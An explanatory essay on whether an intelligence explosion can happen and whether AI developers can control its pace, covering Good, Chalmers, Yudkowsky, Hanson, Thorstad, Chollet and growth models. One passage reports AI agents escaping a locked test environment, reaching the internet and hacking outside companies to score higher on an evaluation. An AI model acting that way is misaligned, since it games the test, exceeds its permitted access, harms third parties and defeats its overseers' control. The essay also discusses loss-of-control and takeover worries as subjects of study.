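# The intelligence explosion and whether AI developers can control the pace of AI progress

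## What an intelligence explosion is and what controlling it would mean

An intelligence explosion is a self-reinforcing rise in the capability of artificial intelligence, in which each improvement makes the next one come faster. It would begin once AI systems did much of the work of building better AI systems, which is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI). In the wide sense, RSI covers any contribution that AI makes to AI development, with or without human involvement. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses the term more narrowly for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, which it said did not yet exist. RSI in the wide sense is already routine at the leading companies, but experts disagree about whether it will lead to an explosion and whether anyone could control its pace if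 it did.

### Good's argument

The term comes from the mathematician I. J. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that he finished in 1964 and that later writers often date to 1965. Good had broken codes alongside Alan Turing during the Second World War. His argument takes up a single paragraph:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever.
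2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

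A colleague of Good's saw no point in building a machine as clever as a person, since people are much easier to produce. Good agreed that such a machine would be a waste of money. But if engineers could build one at all, he thought it "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost.

The argument's weak point is the move from step 3 to step 4. If such a machine existed, it more or less follows that it could design a better one. But it doesn't follow that each new machine would take less time to develop than the last, since each gain might be harder to find than the one before, or might have to wait years for new hardware. Good gives no rates in his paragraph. According to an entry on the forum site GreaterWrong, later philosophers, including David Chalmers, have restated the argument with more of its premises made explicit.

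People who quote Good usually drop the proviso about docility. The documentary maker James Barrat restored it in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, and also found an unread biographical note that Good wrote in 1998. The 1964 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In the note, Good suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction", and he wrote that international competition made people unable to prevent the machines from taking over. In 1964 he had wondered whether the machine would cooperate, and by 1998 he doubted that rival countries could hold back from building it.

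### How developers make an AI model, and what AI now contributes

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. Developers train the model rather than writing its behaviour by hand. They feed it enormous amounts of text, images or other data, and a training procedure adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. A further round of training, called post-training, then makes the model more useful and better at particular kinds of task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. It also finds that earlier gains came mostly from making models bigger, while recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting the model do more calculation before it answers.

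Compute, the amount of calculation available, is the most expensive input to AI progress. Algorithms are the methods that turn compute into capability, and algorithmic progress means getting the same capability with less compute. Developers also need data and experiments. Experiments are necessary because nobody can tell from first principles which research ideas will work, and running them also uses compute. Finally, developers need people to think of the ideas, write the code and decide what to try next.

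A small example shows several of these at work. OpenAI's language model GPT-2 took 168 hours to train on 32 chips in 2019. In early 2026 the researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model of about the same ability in three hours on eight chips, according to an Economist article that ran in the Hindustan Times, *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* (2026). The chip-hours needed fell from 5,376 to 24, partly because of better chips and partly because of better methods. Karpathy took a few more months to cut the time to just over two hours. He then gave the job to an AI agent, which cut it to one hour and 39 minutes in a week. The agent's changes were mundane, such as better starting values for the training run, but Karpathy had missed them. This is recursive self-improvement in the wide sense, though on a small scale and with a person choosing the goal.

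Inside the companies, AI took over engineering first. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with researchers, forecasters and policy experts. It divides AI research and development (AI R&D) into the work of research engineers, who write the code for experiments, keep them running and fix bugs, and the work of research scientists, who form hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas deserve compute. At the time of the workshop, AI was most useful for engineering, especially coding. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, and it could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. Anthropic still saw a large gap in Claude's ability to choose goals, which includes judging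 which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an idea. The boundary between the work AI can do and the work it can't has moved with each generation of models.

AI supplies data too. One company employee at the workshop had used internal AI tools to produce around a thousand new training environments for future models, far more than he could have made alone. Models also grade other models' outputs, a job that once needed human judgement.

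Compute is the input to AI progress that AI cannot produce just by writing code. An AI system can use chips more efficiently and help design new ones, but somebody still has to manufacture, house and power them. Companies divide their chips among serving paying customers, training new models and doing open-ended research, so in the short term a surge in customer demand leaves fewer chips for research.

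### Three feedback loops

Good wrote about machines designing machines in general. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three loops through which AI could improve AI, which differ in what they need from the physical world.

In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, training data and post-training methods, and these produce AI that is better at finding further improvements. No new hardware is necessary. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months, though many post-training improvements are much quicker.

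In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia (which designs chips), TSMC (which makes them), and ASML (which builds machines TSMC uses to make them). Better chips let developers train stronger models and run more copies of them, and those copies then work on improving chips further. The delay in this loop is many months, because factories must adopt the new technology and then produce enough chips to affect AI development.

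In the chip production loop, AI and robots build the factories, mine the materials and run the plants, so chips increase in number as well as quality. A new chip factory takes years to build.

Davidson and colleagues expect software work to be automated first, then chip research, then chip production. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can observe their own workflows and generate their own training data. Chip research depends on physical tests and on specialist knowledge passed from master to apprentice outside the AI companies. Production needs advanced robots. Because earlier feedback loops would continue when later ones started, they describe three possible explosions: a software intelligence explosion, an "AI-technology" explosion that also needs better chips, and a "full-stack" explosion that needs the whole industrial base.

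Who would control an intelligence explosion depends on which kind it is. A software explosion would be controlled by whoever holds the existing AI chips and the best algorithms. These are mostly US companies, and possibly just one company would have control. An AI-technology explosion would give indirect power to the owners of the semiconductor supply chain in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A full-stack explosion would also involve mining, construction and energy, which would give some influence to countries that can expand industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states.

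The software loop would be hard to slow down because it is the fastest of the three and the fewest outsiders could interrupt it. It could run on chips already in data centres, so a government that regulated only the sale of new chips would have little control over it. A full-stack explosion would depend on factories, power plants and permits in many places, and would give far more warning.

### Steady, accelerating and fading growth

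Fast growth and accelerating growth are easy to confuse. Suppose some measure of AI capability doubles in twelve months. After that, it might keep doubling every twelve months, or each doubling might take half as long as the one before, or twice as long. The table shows the month in which the measure reaches each level in each case.

| Level, compared with the start | Steady | Accelerating | Fading |
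|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 times | 24 | 18 | 36 |
| 8 times | 36 | 21 | 84 |
| 16 times | 48 | 22.5 | 180 |
| 32 times | 60 | 23.25 | 372 |

Steady exponential growth can be fast. Doubling every year gives a thousandfold increase in ten years, and real trends have been steeper. Davidson and colleagues, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, estimate that "effective compute" (hardware and algorithmic gains multiplied together) has recently grown about tenfold a year. Growth that stays at tenfold a year is still steady exponential growth, not an explosion.

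In the accelerating column, every later doubling falls before month 24, however many there are. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and in theory it reaches infinity at a fixed date. Real delays would break the pattern well before then. For example, the fourth doubling takes about six weeks, half the time developers need to train a new leading model.

All three columns are the same at month 12, which suggests that an explosion would be hard to recognise early. Participants in a workshop described by Toner and colleagues reached no consensus on whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or to plateau. Toner and colleagues doubted that new data would settle the matter in advance, because each camp could explain away the other's evidence. Whether a fully automated loop accelerates depends on how much progress a doubling of research effort produces, and growth models can be used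 to state that condition exactly.

### Three questions that people run together

The columns of the table concern whether AI progress will accelerate. Progress could accelerate only once, jumping to a higher speed when AI first takes over a large part of research and then staying at that speed. Davidson and colleagues would call this an intelligence explosion if the new speed were high enough, even though the improvements would not be speeding one another up.

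Whether progress will run away depends on how long the acceleration lasts. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find plausible, a software explosion starts quickly and then slows after effective compute has grown about a thousandfold, which they equate to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. That would be a lot to absorb in a short time, but far less than the explosion Good had in mind. They also estimate, very roughly, that software could improve a trillionfold before reaching physical limits. If that is roughly right, a loop that stalled early would have stalled for some reason other than physical limits.

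Whether anyone can choose the pace is a separate question, because it depends on people and institutions as well as on technology. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that progress would accelerate after full automation at about 50% for the software loop alone, 75% with chip technology added and 90% with all three loops. Those figures deliberately leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, so they don't show whether anyone could slow progress. A person can think an explosion is likely and also think that governments could stop it, or expect steady growth that no company can slow.

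The questions do overlap in one respect, because people have some control over the speed of research as long as it depends on their judgement. In a fully automated loop, as Anthropic describes it, the pace would depend on the supply of compute and on how fast the systems found new efficiencies. Controlling the pace would then largely mean controlling chips.

### Control of pace and control of behaviour

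Discussions of "controlling AI" usually concern behaviour: whether a system does what its developers intend, and whether they can correct it or switch it off. Good's proviso concerns this kind of control. So does the phrase "loss of control", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses for AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Control of pace is the ability to slow, stop or schedule the growth of AI capability. Developers can have one kind of control without the other. Companies with perfectly obedient models could still be in a race that none of them can leave, and a company that has stopped all training may still have a badly behaved model on its servers.

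OpenAI disclosed that in July 2026 its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. This was a failure to control the agents' behaviour. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. In doing so, OpenAI controlled the pace of its own progress, but not that of other developers.

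A week later, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI progress, since the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They did not ask anyone to slow down. They also did not specify what pacing would involve, and Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026) criticises the word as vague enough to cover many different policies.

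A single developer can pause its work whenever its leaders decide to. Anthropic says such a pause is "achievable immediately" but thinks it would mainly change which company is in front. So a developer can control its own pace but still have little influence on the overall pace of AI progress.

All the leading developers together could slow progress at the frontier if each could trust the others to keep to the agreement. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if the others verifiably did the same. Companies in several countries would have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who judges disputes. They would also need a way to detect cheating, which is difficult because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. In the United States, rivals who agree to hold back their products may also face legal challenges under competition law, a problem that one of the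 OpenAI signatories raised.

Governments can force AI companies to do things that the companies could otherwise only promise to do. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that US export controls had taken two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, out of use for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities to be similar. These measures governed who could use a finished model. Companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them, so work on the next model can continue while a government delays a release. A government's orders also have little effect on developers abroad, and the signatories described countries as being under the same pressure as companies not to slow down alone.

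## Philosophical arguments for and against an intelligence explosion

The question of control matters only if an intelligence explosion is possible. Good's paragraph leaves out most of the steps that would lead to one. Later writers filled them in, and much of the dispute is now about one of them, the claim that a gain in intelligence brings an equal gain in the ability to design intelligence.

### Chalmers's argument

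The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument its most careful form. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
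2. If AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, a far more cautious timeline than most believers in an explosion give. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a law against building them. If a better machine were too hard to design, that would not be a defeater, but it would make premise 2 or 3 false.

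Chalmers has two arguments for premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Some philosophers deny that such a machine would really understand anything or be conscious. Chalmers avoids this dispute by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world even if it had no understanding or consciousness.

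Chalmers's second premise depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction isn't extendible, and neither is copying a brain neuron by neuron, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is, since engineers can improve the training procedure and extend the training. AI companies now use machine learning to build their systems, so the premise seems more plausible than it did in 2010.

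Premise 3 contains Good's reasoning. Let AI₁ be the first AI+ system, AI₀ its creator, and δ the gap in intelligence between them. Suppose that each system can build a successor that is more intelligent than it by at least δ. Then AI₁ builds AI₂, AI₂ builds AI₃, and after enough generations the result is AI++. If δ is a 10% increase and AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence, 49 generations are enough.

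### The proportionality thesis

The last step assumes the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Without something like it, premise 3 loses its support. Chalmers describes how the thesis might fail, with a 10% gain leading to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded, these gains level off about 21% above the starting point, so the machines would keep improving forever without getting close to AI++. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) reports that the AI researcher Toby Walsh made the same objection, that a system might improve itself infinitely many times while its intelligence stayed below some bound.

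Chalmers (2012) returned to the thesis in *The Singularity: A Reply*, after 26 commentaries on his article had appeared. One commentator, Drew McDermott, had objected that ever-smaller increases reach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions already require every increase to be at least δ. They do, but a critic can instead deny that systems will always be able to make an increase of that size, as Chalmers acknowledged. He was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the success of his argument might depend largely on it.

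The reply also includes a parody that a teacher put to him at Berkeley. A superteacher would surpass every existing teacher, and training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this to happen. A teacher who is 10% better probably doesn't produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and pupils' brains have limited capacity. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone can't make Good's argument work. A defender has to identify a relevant difference between designing AI and teaching. One possible difference is that an AI designer can rebuild the system that does the learning, which a teacher can't do.

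Another gap in the argument is how long each generation takes. If every generation adds 10% and takes a year, growth is steady rather than accelerating. To justify "soon after", Chalmers adds that AI+ systems would run on much faster hardware than brains do, but this gives only one jump in speed. For progress to keep accelerating, each generation would have to arrive sooner than the last, either because the designers think faster or because their skill grows faster than the difficulty of the work. Chalmers treats a "speed explosion" and an intelligence explosion as logically independent, and *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) also separates the two.

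Chalmers's direct evidence for proportionality is thin. He writes that even among humans, a fairly small difference in design ability, such as that between Turing and an average person, seems to determine whether someone designs a computer or nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad gives two good reasons to doubt this. First, the example comes from the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it can't show whether high returns would last through many rounds of improvement. Second, the example conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still much worse at designing computers, and it isn't clear that Turing's machines could design anything at all.

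Chalmers can avoid part of the second problem, because he also has a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It needs some capacity G such that systems with more G can create systems with proportionately more G. It also needs a capacity H that people care about and that rises when G rises far enough. Programming ability might be G, and scientific reasoning might be H. This version suits present AI better, since AI companies can observe how well a model programs without agreeing on what intelligence is. But G could explode while H hardly rose. For example, an AI might become extremely good at writing AI code and remain mediocre at diplomacy. Chalmers thinks this is less likely than it sounds, because a system that is poor at H might still be good at building other systems that have H.

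Chalmers concludes that there is a prima facie case for an explosion of several interesting capacities, and he thinks the most likely obstacles are motivational. People might decide not to build the systems, or might prevent others from building them. When he raised this with cadets and staff at West Point, the consensus was that the US government would not try to prevent AI+, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to develop it first.

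### Yudkowsky's case for high returns

If the debate depends on the proportionality thesis, settling it requires an estimate of how much further cognitive ability a system gets by investing its existing ability in better algorithms, faster computers or more of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the fullest early attempt at this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013).

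Yudkowsky illustrates the question with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. A reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. In Chicago k was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The example separates two quantities that people often merge, the return on each round and the time a round takes. Yudkowsky doesn't argue that AI must behave like uranium.

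If k is well below 1, AI research gets logarithmic returns, leading to an "intelligence fizzle". If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the world economy. If k is well above 1 and delays are short, a single system can improve itself faster than anyone can react. Yudkowsky expects the third outcome, mainly for three reasons.

His main evidence is human evolution. If better brains became exponentially harder to design, each step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken natural selection far longer than the last, but the fossil record shows no such slowdown. Natural selection is also slow and inefficient. A mutation that gives a 3% advantage has about a 6% chance of spreading through a population, and in a population of 100,000 this takes around 768 generations. He reasons that if such a slow process could keep improving brains, engineers who can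 plan ahead should do better.

Yudkowsky also argues that human history has never shown what happens when a mind can improve its own design. People invented agriculture, science and computers with essentially the same brains, and they couldn't use these inventions to speed up their neurons or rewrite their mental algorithms, whereas an AI could make equivalent changes to itself. Finally, he thinks intelligence could go far beyond the human level, because evolution shaped human brains for making bows and outwitting rivals, and most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

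The evolutionary evidence gives some support for an intelligence explosion, but less than Yudkowsky thinks. He reads the record as showing linear or slightly better returns to selection pressure. If returns are exactly linear and an AI system's own ability replaces natural selection as the source of pressure, that ability grows exponentially at a constant rate. Doubling times shrink only if returns are better than linear, and he concedes that the apparent acceleration in brain growth might only reflect stronger selection for intelligence. He also accepts that the difficulty of a problem may follow a different curve for engineers than for evolution, although he expects the engineers' curve to be lower throughout.

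### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson has been the most persistent critic of this picture. He and Yudkowsky argued about it on a blog in late 2008 and in person in 2011. Hanson objects to what he calls a "local" explosion. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes his description of this scenario, in which a small team and its AI start with resources that are tiny on a world scale, find one big innovation in software architecture, and use it to pull away from everyone else.

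In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that most innovation consists of many small advances, with an occasional bigger one, and that academic progress, measured by citations, isn't "lumpy" in any field. If AI improves through thousands of small advances in many firms' products and tools, no single system contributes more than a small share of the progress, and each system improves mostly because of advances in the rest of the economy.

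Hanson accepts that economic growth could speed up enormously, but he denies that one project would get the speed-up alone. Yudkowsky reports that in Hanson's own model of an economy that can run human-equivalent workers on computers, output doubles in somewhere between a month and a year.

Yudkowsky and Hanson therefore disagree about how gains spread as well as how large they are. Yudkowsky argues that although knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, the country with the most doesn't pull further and further ahead, because knowledge crosses borders and lets other countries catch up easily. Early humans pulled away from chimpanzees because chimpanzees couldn't import human genes. By the same reasoning, the leading AI project is less likely to pull away if projects share code, publish results and sell each other improvements than if they keep secrets and their systems are too different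 to exchange parts. Yudkowsky admitted that the rapid progress of open-source chess programs had moved him some way towards Hanson's view. He still thought that sufficiently high returns would produce a single winner in any case, because even a seven-day lead could become impossible to close.

Current AI research doesn't fit either account neatly. Karpathy's agent made the kind of mundane changes that Hanson says make up most innovation, but it found them in a week. A single project with enough automated researchers could accumulate small improvements quickly, so Hanson's evidence that innovation comes mostly from small improvements doesn't rule out a local explosion. It is strong evidence against an explosion that depends on one decisive discovery.

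### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he objects to the growth rates. An explosion, as he defines it, requires accelerating growth that lasts through several orders of magnitude, and he thinks such an unusual claim needs correspondingly strong evidence. Fast growth often fades. World population, for example, had been growing hyperbolically, and a well-known 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. The UN projection that Thorstad cites has it leveling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

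Thorstad then argues that good ideas become harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it yielded less than one. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. He says replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't help, because the problem gets harder no matter who works on it.

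Even if all of this is true, an explosion could still follow. Chips kept improving exponentially through that eighteen-fold fall in research productivity because companies put far more people and money into the work. If AI does the research, progress in AI supplies the additional researchers. An explosion then depends on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty of research, which falling productivity alone doesn't determine. Thorstad notes that several models of explosive growth already include diminishing research productivity.

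He also worries about bottlenecks. If a tenth of a process can't be sped up, the whole process can become at most ten times faster, even if the rest takes no time at all. Mining, building factories and generating power all take time, and one slow step could hold up the others. Yudkowsky answers that an intelligent system, unlike uranium bricks, looks for ways round an obstacle. It might, for example, search for better algorithms rather than wait for new chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* studies this kind of software-driven explosion, in which factories and mines are no longer bottlenecks. Experiments would still need compute, however, so most of the objection still applies to them. But even if bottlenecks limited the speed-up to tenfold, a decade of progress would take only a year.

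Physical limits also stop growth eventually. Thorstad's example is again the chip industry, whose smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom and whose factories cost billions of dollars. Both sides agree that limits exist, but they disagree about how far away they are. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped near the upper limit of intelligence. Yudkowsky notes that signals in the brain travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, and he estimates that thinking could go a million times faster without exotic hardware. These replies make it very unlikely that human intelligence is the upper limit. They don't show that a self-improving system could reach the distant limits quickly, and Thorstad claims only that growth would slow on the way.

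The last objection is Thorstad's argument that intelligence grows more slowly than its inputs. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each field, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best chips rose about 33 million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that the intelligence of computers grew by as much.

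Whether a gain counts as "linear", however, depends on the scale. Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which a fixed gap in points corresponds to a fixed chance of winning. A steady rise in rating therefore means an exponential rise in the odds of beating an unchanged opponent. Chalmers, arguing for the other side, had also conceded that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, such as a logarithmic one. Neither side can therefore strengthen its case much by choosing a different scale. The useful measure is how much AI research a system can do, which chess ratings don't measure.

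Better methods can also substitute for computing power. By Yudkowsky's figures, Deep Blue had a chess rating of about 2,700 using 11.8 billion operations a second, while the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 using 2.4 billion, about a fifth as many. Thorstad's evidence is a serious problem for the view that faster chips alone will produce an explosion, but a smaller one for the view that software will.

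His objections are strongest against a well-known argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom calculates how fast a system's intelligence grows by dividing the design effort applied to it by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. In his explosive case, recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. The system's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Bostrom supported the assumption of falling recalcitrance by supposing that systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort. But the semiconductor figures show that the effort had not been constant, so this history suggests that recalcitrance was rising.

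### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, raised a different objection in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A brain works only together with a body, an upbringing and a culture, and most of what makes people capable is outside their heads, in books, tools and institutions. Chollet concluded that a better brain in the same surroundings would soon reach the limits they set. In his view, only civilisation as a whole improves itself, and it has done so for centuries without an intelligence explosion.

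Some of Chalmers's commentators had raised similar worries about embodiment and culture, and he replied that developers can give an AI a body and surround it with other intelligent systems. AI research needs only code, data, chips and the published literature, all of which an AI company already has. The comparison with chimpanzees is also evidence against Chollet's argument. A chimpanzee raised in a human home doesn't learn to program, so differences between brains matter a great deal even when the surroundings are the same. Civilisation improved its tools while its members' brains stayed the same, so its steady progress doesn't show what would happen if the brains improved too.

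The part of Chollet's objection that survives is about speed. If a system's environment gives feedback slowly, a faster thinker spends more of its time waiting. A system that needs a three-month training run to test an idea can't get the result sooner by being more intelligent. In this form, the objection is close to Thorstad's bottleneck, with experiments as the step that is hard to speed up. It also strengthens the worry about G and H, because a system whose environment is all code may improve quickly at coding and much less at anything that depends on patients, customers or voters.

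### From possibility to numbers

None of these objections shows that an explosion is impossible. There is no known reason why human intelligence should be the maximum, and progress can accelerate despite diminishing returns as long as returns don't fall too fast. The arguments for an explosion don't show that it is likely either. Chalmers says he has no conclusive argument against the obstacles, and Thorstad is right to ask for strong evidence of sustained growth.

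Historical precedents don't settle the question. Yudkowsky lists about a dozen, including brains, chess programs, chip factories, scientific papers and the printing press, and they follow different curves. Anyone can pick the precedent that supports their view, which he calls "reference class tennis". He proposes that each side write down the curves it assumes and check them against all of the history at once. Even if that went well, he expects it to give rough answers to a few yes-or-no questions, not a forecast of how an intelligence explosion would unfold.

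The debate has clarified what researchers would need to measure: how much AI progress an additional unit of research effort produces, how long each round of improvement takes, how much of the work is hard to speed up, and how easily rivals can copy a gain. Chalmers and Thorstad could agree on every definition and still disagree about whether a 10% improvement leads to a further improvement of 5% or 15%, a question that further analysis of the concept of intelligence won't settle.

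## Growth models and the conditions for runaway improvement

Growth models turn the question of whether a 10% improvement leads to a further 5% or 15% into an equation whose terms researchers can try to measure. The simplest is:

dA/dt = k × A^n

Here A is the level of AI technology. Most modellers take it to be efficiency, meaning how much research labour AI can supply from a fixed amount of compute. The term dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, and the constant k covers everything else that affects that speed, including the number of chips. The exponent n is the strength of the feedback. At n = 0, better AI does nothing to speed up progress, and A rises in a straight line. At n = 1, doubling A doubles the speed of progress, so A grows exponentially, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. When n is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed.

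Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−n) times as long as the one before, because A has twice as far to rise and rises 2^n times as fast. The table shows how many months the later doublings take if the first takes 12 months.

| Doubling | n = 0.5 | n = 1 | n = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 17 | 12 | 8.5 |
| Third | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| Fourth | 34 | 12 | 4.2 |
| Fifth | 48 | 12 | 3 |
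| All later doublings together | no limit | no limit | 7.2 |

At n = 1.5, infinitely many doublings fit into about 41 months. On a graph, the curve climbs towards a vertical line at that date, which mathematicians call a vertical asymptote or a singularity. (In the opening section's table, the accelerating column has n = 2 and the fading column has n = 0.)

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity at the predicted time. The claim is that the curve might fit well while A rises by several orders of magnitude, and then stop fitting. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), frictions in finite natural systems usually bend such curves into an S-shape long before the asymptote.

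In theory, n = 1 is a sharp boundary, but it would be hard to see in data. At n = 1.1, the asymptote is 15 years away. After five years, A would have doubled 5.9 times, compared with 5 times at n = 1 and 4.4 times at n = 0.9. Measurements of AI progress are too rough to separate these cases reliably, even though only n = 1.1 leads to runaway growth.

A one-off jump in speed when AI takes over research is a rise in k, so it doesn't show that n is above 1 either. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models this jump separately from how the pace changes afterwards.

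### Where the exponent comes from

Most recent models get n from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe research in general:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is how productive each researcher is. The parameters λ and β describe two ways research gets less productive.

The first, λ (lambda), measures duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers working at the same time make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them do the same work or get in each other's way, an effect economists call "stepping on toes".

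The second, β (beta), measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, an effect called "fishing out". With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A divides its growth rate by 2^β. If β = 0.4, for example, the growth rate falls by about a quarter with each doubling.

If the number of researchers never changed, n would be 1 − β, which is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find, so growth would fade. According to Jones, growth hasn't faded because the number of researchers has grown exponentially.

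Automation changes this because AI can supply the researchers. If AI does all the research, the amount of research labour is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency with which AI uses it, so L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

The exponent is now n = 1 + λ − β. It is above 1 if λ is greater than β, which is the same as saying that r = λ/β is greater than 1. This ratio is the returns to research, or roughly how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. (Ord writes r for the exponent itself, so his r is n, not λ/β.)

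If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.5. When efficiency doubles, AI labour doubles too, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.6, or 1.52. But ideas also become harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^0.4, or 1.32. The growth rate therefore ends up 15% higher, and the next doubling takes 13% less time. If λ were 0.4 and β were 0.6, the next doubling would take 15% longer.

If r is above 1, the loop accelerates, but r alone doesn't determine how quickly or when it would reach the asymptote. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5 and n is 1.2, and a first doubling of 12 months puts the asymptote almost eight years away. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, r is still 1.5, but n is only 1.1, and the same first doubling puts the asymptote 15 years away.

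Compute affects the date of a software explosion but not the exponent, because C is inside k. At λ = 0.6, halving the number of chips would make every doubling take about 1.5 times as long but leave r unchanged. A cap on chips would therefore slow a software explosion without preventing it, at least in this model. The cap would have a larger effect if experiments need compute that researchers can't replace with more thinking.

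The A in these equations is efficiency, not intelligence. Ord points out that, strictly speaking, the model describes an explosion of labour, in which the same chips run more and more researchers of fixed ability. He treats it as a lower bound, since AI could also make its successors more intelligent whenever that was a better use of its time. But it is a lower bound only if the model's other assumptions hold, including that each gain feeds back immediately.

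### The time for one trip round the loop

In the equation, every small gain in efficiency immediately speeds up the search for the next one, but real feedback has a delay. If a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the howl rises in steps. In AI development the steps are much longer, because researchers must find an improvement, train a model with it and put that model to work before it can help them find the next improvement. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time.

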